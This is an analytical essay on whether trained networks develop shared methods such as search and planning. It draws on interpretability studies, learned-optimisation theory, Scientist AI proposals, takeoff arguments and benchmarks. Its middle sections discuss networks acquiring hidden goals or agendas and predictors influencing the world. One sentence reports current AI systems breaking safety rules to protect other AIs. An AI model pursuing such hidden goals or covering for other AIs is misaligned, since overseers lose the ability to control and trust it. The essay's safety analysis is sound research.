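A network may also learn from its prompt without anything like gradient descent. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces two circuits in small transformers trained on sequences of ten symbols, where each symbol depends only on the one before. One circuit finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and averages what came next, so after A B C A B D A it would predict B. The other works like the specialised predictor for topics. It identifies the training source and recalls that source's stored probabilities.

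Counting what followed each symbol gives the probabilities that make the observed sequence most likely. Someone who saw only the predictions could therefore say that the first circuit maximises a likelihood, although it only looks up what followed earlier occurrences of a symbol and averages the results.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small networks can learn different methods for the same simple arithmetic task. They trained the networks to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and the networks learned to place the numbers around circles. Some used the "clock" method, which adds the two angles. Others used the "pizza" method, which averages the two points and works from the direction of the midpoint. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that gives 6. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, which has no direction,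 so the pizza method needs several circles to work reliably. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used both.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the network then combines the groups' outputs. So whether the networks converged on one method depends on how much detail is included in the description of the method. The difference between the two versions still matters for predicting when a network will fail.

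### Inside language models

Language models seem to do some arithmetic by combining partial rules. In 2025 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced much of their accuracy on short problems to neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this result with the algorithms found in game-playing networks. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 90 and 97, only 95 fits.

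Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found more structure in 2025, reporting that several language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like the clock method. The findings are compatible, because a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 could be one part of a calculation on a circle of ten. They also concern only answers that a model gives without writing out its working. When a model writes out its working, it can add column by column, following a general procedure that no single pass through its layers contains.

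There is also some evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Anthropic researchers found that candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line of a couplet, and that suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line with a different ending. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations apply to one prompt at a time, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban weights applies to every level.

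For gradient descent, the evidence from full language models is more indirect. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They proved that attention can combine these answers in much the same way as policy gradient, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In experiments with several language models, outputs moved towards the high-scoring examples, which also tended to receive more attention. A model that only imitated the best examples would behave the same way, so these results don't show that language models contain a general optimiser.

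### Discovery and reliance

Training can clearly produce search in a network that nobody designed to search. The Sokoban planner and Leela's look-ahead are specialised, but each network was trained on only one game, so its training did not reward a method that works for others. Their narrowness is therefore weak evidence against a shared method in a network trained on many subjects. Language models are trained on many subjects, but nobody has yet traced one planner or optimiser through several unrelated tasks in the same model.

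How much a network relies on search may depend on how well simpler rules work in its training data. In Sokoban, a push that looks sensible can ruin the level many moves later, so a network without a plan often fails. In chess, a safe move is usually at least reasonable, and Leela learned to favour safe moves strongly enough to override its own look-ahead. A language model could likewise contain a capable planner but often override its conclusions with habits that work on most text. Finding the planner would then show what the model can work out, but would not be enough to predict its behaviour.

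## Whether a shared method would bring goals and sudden gains

The Sokoban network learned to plan because its designers rewarded it for solving levels. Branwen worries that a network could learn something similar from data in which nobody plans anything. If so, removing every trace of human activity from the training data would not guarantee a harmless tool. Another concern is speed, because a system that used one method for everything might improve at everything at once.

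### From physics data to agency

Besides rivers and planets, *The Scaling Hypothesis* discusses atoms and the Game of Life. Branwen begins by arguing that people consist of the same atoms as dust and rock, so no sharp line separates data about agents from data about nature, and a large enough simulation of atoms would eventually contain living things. No real network could run that simulation, so Branwen also considers simpler systems such as the Game of Life, where small patterns called gliders travel across a grid until they run into something. A network can predict the grid with less computation if it follows the gliders and ignores the empty cells. Branwen thinks following a glider is already much of the way to treating it as an agent.

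Computer programs chosen at random are a harder case. Branwen expects that a network trained on programs for one simple computer would learn that computer's rules, but that a network trained on programs for many computers would have to work out which rules were producing each sequence, much as people work out what a neighbour will do next. Branwen suggests that this may be the most basic form of a theory of mind, and concludes that "tampering with data is not a solution".

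These examples stretch the idea of agency considerably. A billiard ball also travels until it hits something, and following it takes only the idea of an object. Branwen regards agency as a continuum, but two points on a continuum can be far apart. To get from forecasting rivers to working against its owners, a network would have to predict some systems by treating them as optimisers, choose its own outputs by optimising their effects, and keep the same goal from one occasion to the next.

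### Predicting a system as if it had aims

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, then compared two descriptions of its path. The device description predicts each move from the previous move and whatever is in front of the triangle. Under the agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. Each description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities based on the triangle's path.

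Suppose the triangle takes 20 identical steps along a corridor towards a balloon, and each step is the single best move. If we describe the triangle as a device, we start by giving each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4 and update these probabilities after each step. The whole walk then has a probability of 1 in 1,771. If we describe it as an agent, we have to allow for four possible target balloons and an unknown rate of mistakes, and the walk has a probability of at least 1 in 84. The odds are therefore at least 21 to 1 in favour of an agent.

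| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples. For a thermostat, the rule "heat the room if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws, because supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A physicist could still describe the stone as an agent by giving it a different aim, to make the action stationary. But the action depends on the stone's potential energy, so anyone who can state that aim already knows the law of gravity.

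The result depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle followed the walls, the device description was strongly favoured over the agent description. The agent description allowed only the four balloons as goals, so it excluded avoiding walls, which one might also call a goal.

The test also can't show how a system works inside. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead, yet the simplest description of its play is that it wants to win. So even when the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour very well, the system may not be optimising anything.

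### From prediction to choice

The observer program, by contrast, had to work out the best route to each balloon before it could judge whether the triangle was heading for one. It therefore contained a planner, although it never chose a move.

Something similar could happen with physics data. A mass on a spring has the Lagrangian ½v² − ½x². Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the Lagrangian of a particle that a force pushes away from a fixed point. This new expression is also the cost function of the drone that had to reach its hovering spot from 1 metre away, so a particle that starts 1 metre from the point and comes to rest after 2 seconds moves exactly as the drone does. A network that could find the particle's motion from those two conditions would have computed the drone's best flight, but one that only stepped forwards from a known starting speed would not have done so, because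 the planner's task is to find that speed.

Branwen is therefore right that a general solver for variational problems would be close to a planner. It would lack only a cost function that represents something worth achieving and a way to act on its answer. People readily supply both. In SayCan, the robot system Branwen gives as an example, a language model works out the steps for fetching a can of Coke and a robot carries them out.

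It is less clear why a network would supply its own goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no such search, so it isn't an optimiser, although the person who designed it was.

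Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learning to predict people could turn a network into an optimiser, because machinery for reasoning about optimisation can probably also carry it out. A person choosing a route compares options, so a good model of that person may need to compare them too. Learning from physics data is less likely to have this effect, because a planet doesn't compare options and its motion can be predicted one step at a time.

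They also argue that varied tasks favour learned optimisers. Suppose training has P bits of effort to spend on N different situations, where each bit halves the range of remaining options. It can tune a separate response to each situation, or build a search that contributes x bits in every situation and takes f(x) bits of effort to build. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

With the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best x is N/2. As the number of situations rises from 10 to 50, search's contribution rises from 5 bits to 25, and tuning's falls from 97.5 bits to 7.5.

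The paper's crucial assumption, given in a footnote, is that building the search takes about the same effort however many situations there are, because optimisation looks the same everywhere. That is very close to the claim that a shared method exists. If each new situation also needs its own formulation, the effort may grow in proportion to N. Writing this effort as N·g(x) turns the total into P/N − g(x) + x. The best x then no longer depends on N, so variety gives no extra reason to learn search.

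### Goals that last

A planner that receives a new goal with each request can still be dangerous if someone gives it a bad one. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about a goal that training has stored in the network's weights and that the network continues to pursue in new situations. In their example, a network learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, since either goal would lead it to the doors during training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a network that seeks red things would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

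A general physics solver seems unlikely to form such a goal, because it has to use a different functional for each kind of system, and a network that favoured one would predict the other systems badly. Training on many systems would therefore tend to keep the method separate from any particular objective. Even in networks that do search, coherent goals may not form. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to such goals, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. The Sokoban planner heads for the targets on every level, but its goal is limited to the current board.

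The objective of accurate prediction stays the same across all the training data. A system with the goal of predicting accurately in the future might try to make the world more predictable. Whether training could produce such a system depends on whether training ever rewards predictions for their effects on the world.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would predict how agents behave without being an agent itself. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. The objective and data would be fixed during training, so the system could improve its score only by changing its own parameters. A reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, can increase its reward by changing the world.

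Under the proposal, human text could stay in the data. A statement X from a web page would be recorded as "someone wrote X", and the system would separately estimate whether X is true. It would treat people's goals as facts to explain instead of habits to copy. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that copying human drives could explain some of current systems' misbehaviour, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. If so, the proposal would remove one source of unwanted goals, even if Branwen is right that others remain.

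Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why a hidden agenda would be unlikely to develop. It would make the system's theory of the world longer, and their method, like Solomonoff's, gives longer theories less weight. Planning how to pursue the agenda would also use up computation that the system needs for accurate predictions.

Branwen's argument weakens the first reason, because if a planner already helps the system predict, an agenda needs only the extra bits that specify a goal and connect the planner to the output. The second reason still applies if the agenda worsens predictions on the training data, but it is weaker if the agenda affects only a few rare answers.

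A predictor can also influence the world by accident. Suppose a trusted forecaster gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, and savers respond by withdrawing their money, which raises the chance to 90%. If the forecast is 5%, they leave their money in the bank and the chance stays at 5%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

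Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, extend the training rule. In their version, developers may not use the effects of releasing a prediction as a training signal, even to choose between saved versions of the model. If several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program called the scaffold chooses between them by criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a fixed rule that would fully determine this choice.

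The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, among predictors initialised at random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

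The result depends on the assumptions that R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The system checks proposed outputs for harm before releasing them, so a dangerous plan might need 20 false assurances of safety. If each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 occurring together would be 10⁻²⁰. But a single hidden goal could cause all 20, so they might not be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern of errors is rare among possible predictors, whatever produces it, and that nothing in training directly rewards it. They concede that their estimate can fail if many predictors with the same loss share the same kind of harmful error.

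If Branwen is right that agency helps with prediction, training might also favour networks that can plan. C could be large if those networks were more likely to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing networks with the same loss and testing whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, predict which networks behave dangerously on substitute tasks.

The proposal is also some way from a working system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for relabelling text but doesn't provide an algorithm that meets them. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents that people build using the predictor. The 2025 paper notes that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations into its next question. A predictor with no goals would therefore remove the danger of a goal that nobody chose, but it would not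 be the guaranteed harmless tool that Branwen doubts is possible.

### How fast one improvement would spread

*Takeoff* is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed depends partly on whether the compact or the ensemble hypothesis is right. Suppose a system works in 20 fields, and each month's research makes one method 10% better. If the system uses a single method for every field, it becomes 3.1 times as good in all of them after a year. If it uses a separate method for each field and researchers divide their time equally, the year's 12 improvements are spread over 20 methods, and the average field becomes about 6% better.

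The difference shrinks if one of the 20 fields is AI research. Researchers could spend the first year on the method used to design the other methods, make it 3.1 times as good, and then use it to improve the other 19 more quickly. A better way of producing specialised methods could therefore be enough for a fast takeoff, even without one method of reasoning for every problem.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its account of advanced AI on this idea, describing AI as a growing collection of services, one of which develops new services. As AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, progress can speed up across the whole collection without any single agent rewriting itself. The services can provide agents but do not need them in order to improve. A service can also have broad knowledge and a narrow job. A translation system, for example, translates better if it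 knows a lot about the world.

In Drexler's model, very fast progress could come from systems with no lasting goals of their own, so the two consequences that people often draw from convergence need not occur together. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many narrow services might also make learned optimisers less likely, since each service would train on less varied tasks. Drexler warns that the services could still help people build dangerous agents or give bad actors new capabilities. Developers have also moved away from narrow training, and one language model now often translates, writes programs and proves theorems with the same weights.

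Limits on computation are a reason to expect some specialisation even within a general system. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that a predictor would use quantum physics for small molecules, chemical approximations for larger ones and biological concepts for living things, because quantum physics would take too long to apply to a cell. LeCun makes a similar point in his conversation with Manyika, remarking that nobody would use quantum field theory to describe two people talking. A better chemical approximation would do little to improve predictions about conversations.

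### General factors in benchmark scores

If one ability underlies performance in many fields, models that do well on one test should do well on others. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that account for the correlations among many scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component accounted for most of the variation in standard benchmark scores.

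A strong common factor would not show that the models use the same method across tasks. Three models could each have one solver for algebra and another for French, with nothing in common between the two solvers. Say the second model is trained on ten times as much data as the first, and the third on ten times as much again. The models score 40, 60 and 80 in algebra and 50, 65 and 80 in French. The scores are perfectly correlated because more data helped both solvers.

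An experiment on a single model would be more informative. Researchers could train it further on algebra alone and measure any change in its French. They would also need a control model given the same amount of extra training on unrelated material, since extra training can affect a model in other ways.

### Reasoning and vision

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is a method that already works across many subjects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this helps with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a formatting instruction. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without letting them use external tools.

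The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This suggests that reasoning is a shared method that helps much more with some tasks than others. If a model has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from a wrong description.

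The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and about 58% of the questions include an image. The smaller benefit from extra reasoning is better evidence, because it comes from comparing the same models with more and less reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

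The errors seem to cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which makes 16 answers. If a model had an independent 2% chance of error on every answer, it would manage this about 72% of the time. The five best models averaged 85.8%, although some of them made more errors than that on a single try. They must therefore have been very reliable on most groups and weak on a few. General ability had not removed these local weaknesses. (People are not perfect at these tasks either, and individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right.)

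A weakness in one skill can limit the value of a general gain. Suppose a job has ten text steps and ten image steps, and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds on 99% of text steps and 97% of image steps, it completes 67% of jobs. Making text errors ten times rarer raises this to only 73%. But much of AI research consists of code and mathematics, where poor vision is less of an obstacle, so models that still miscount mugs could speed up research. Kelly and colleagues contrast the models' simple errors with successes such as AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem.

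### Protein design

Specialised models have a strong record in protein design. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he hoped for more general ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes one, GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function. Like language models, it improved predictably with more data and a larger network. The training method therefore carried over from language to proteins, but OpenAI still made a separate model for proteins.

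A general-purpose model that designed proteins as well as specialised models do would count against a strong reading of LeCun's remark. It would not prove that the model used a single method, because the model might have learned much about proteins from its training data or passed parts of the work to specialised models. Researchers could look for a shared method by improving a general model's mathematical ability without teaching it any new biology, then measuring whether its protein designs got better.
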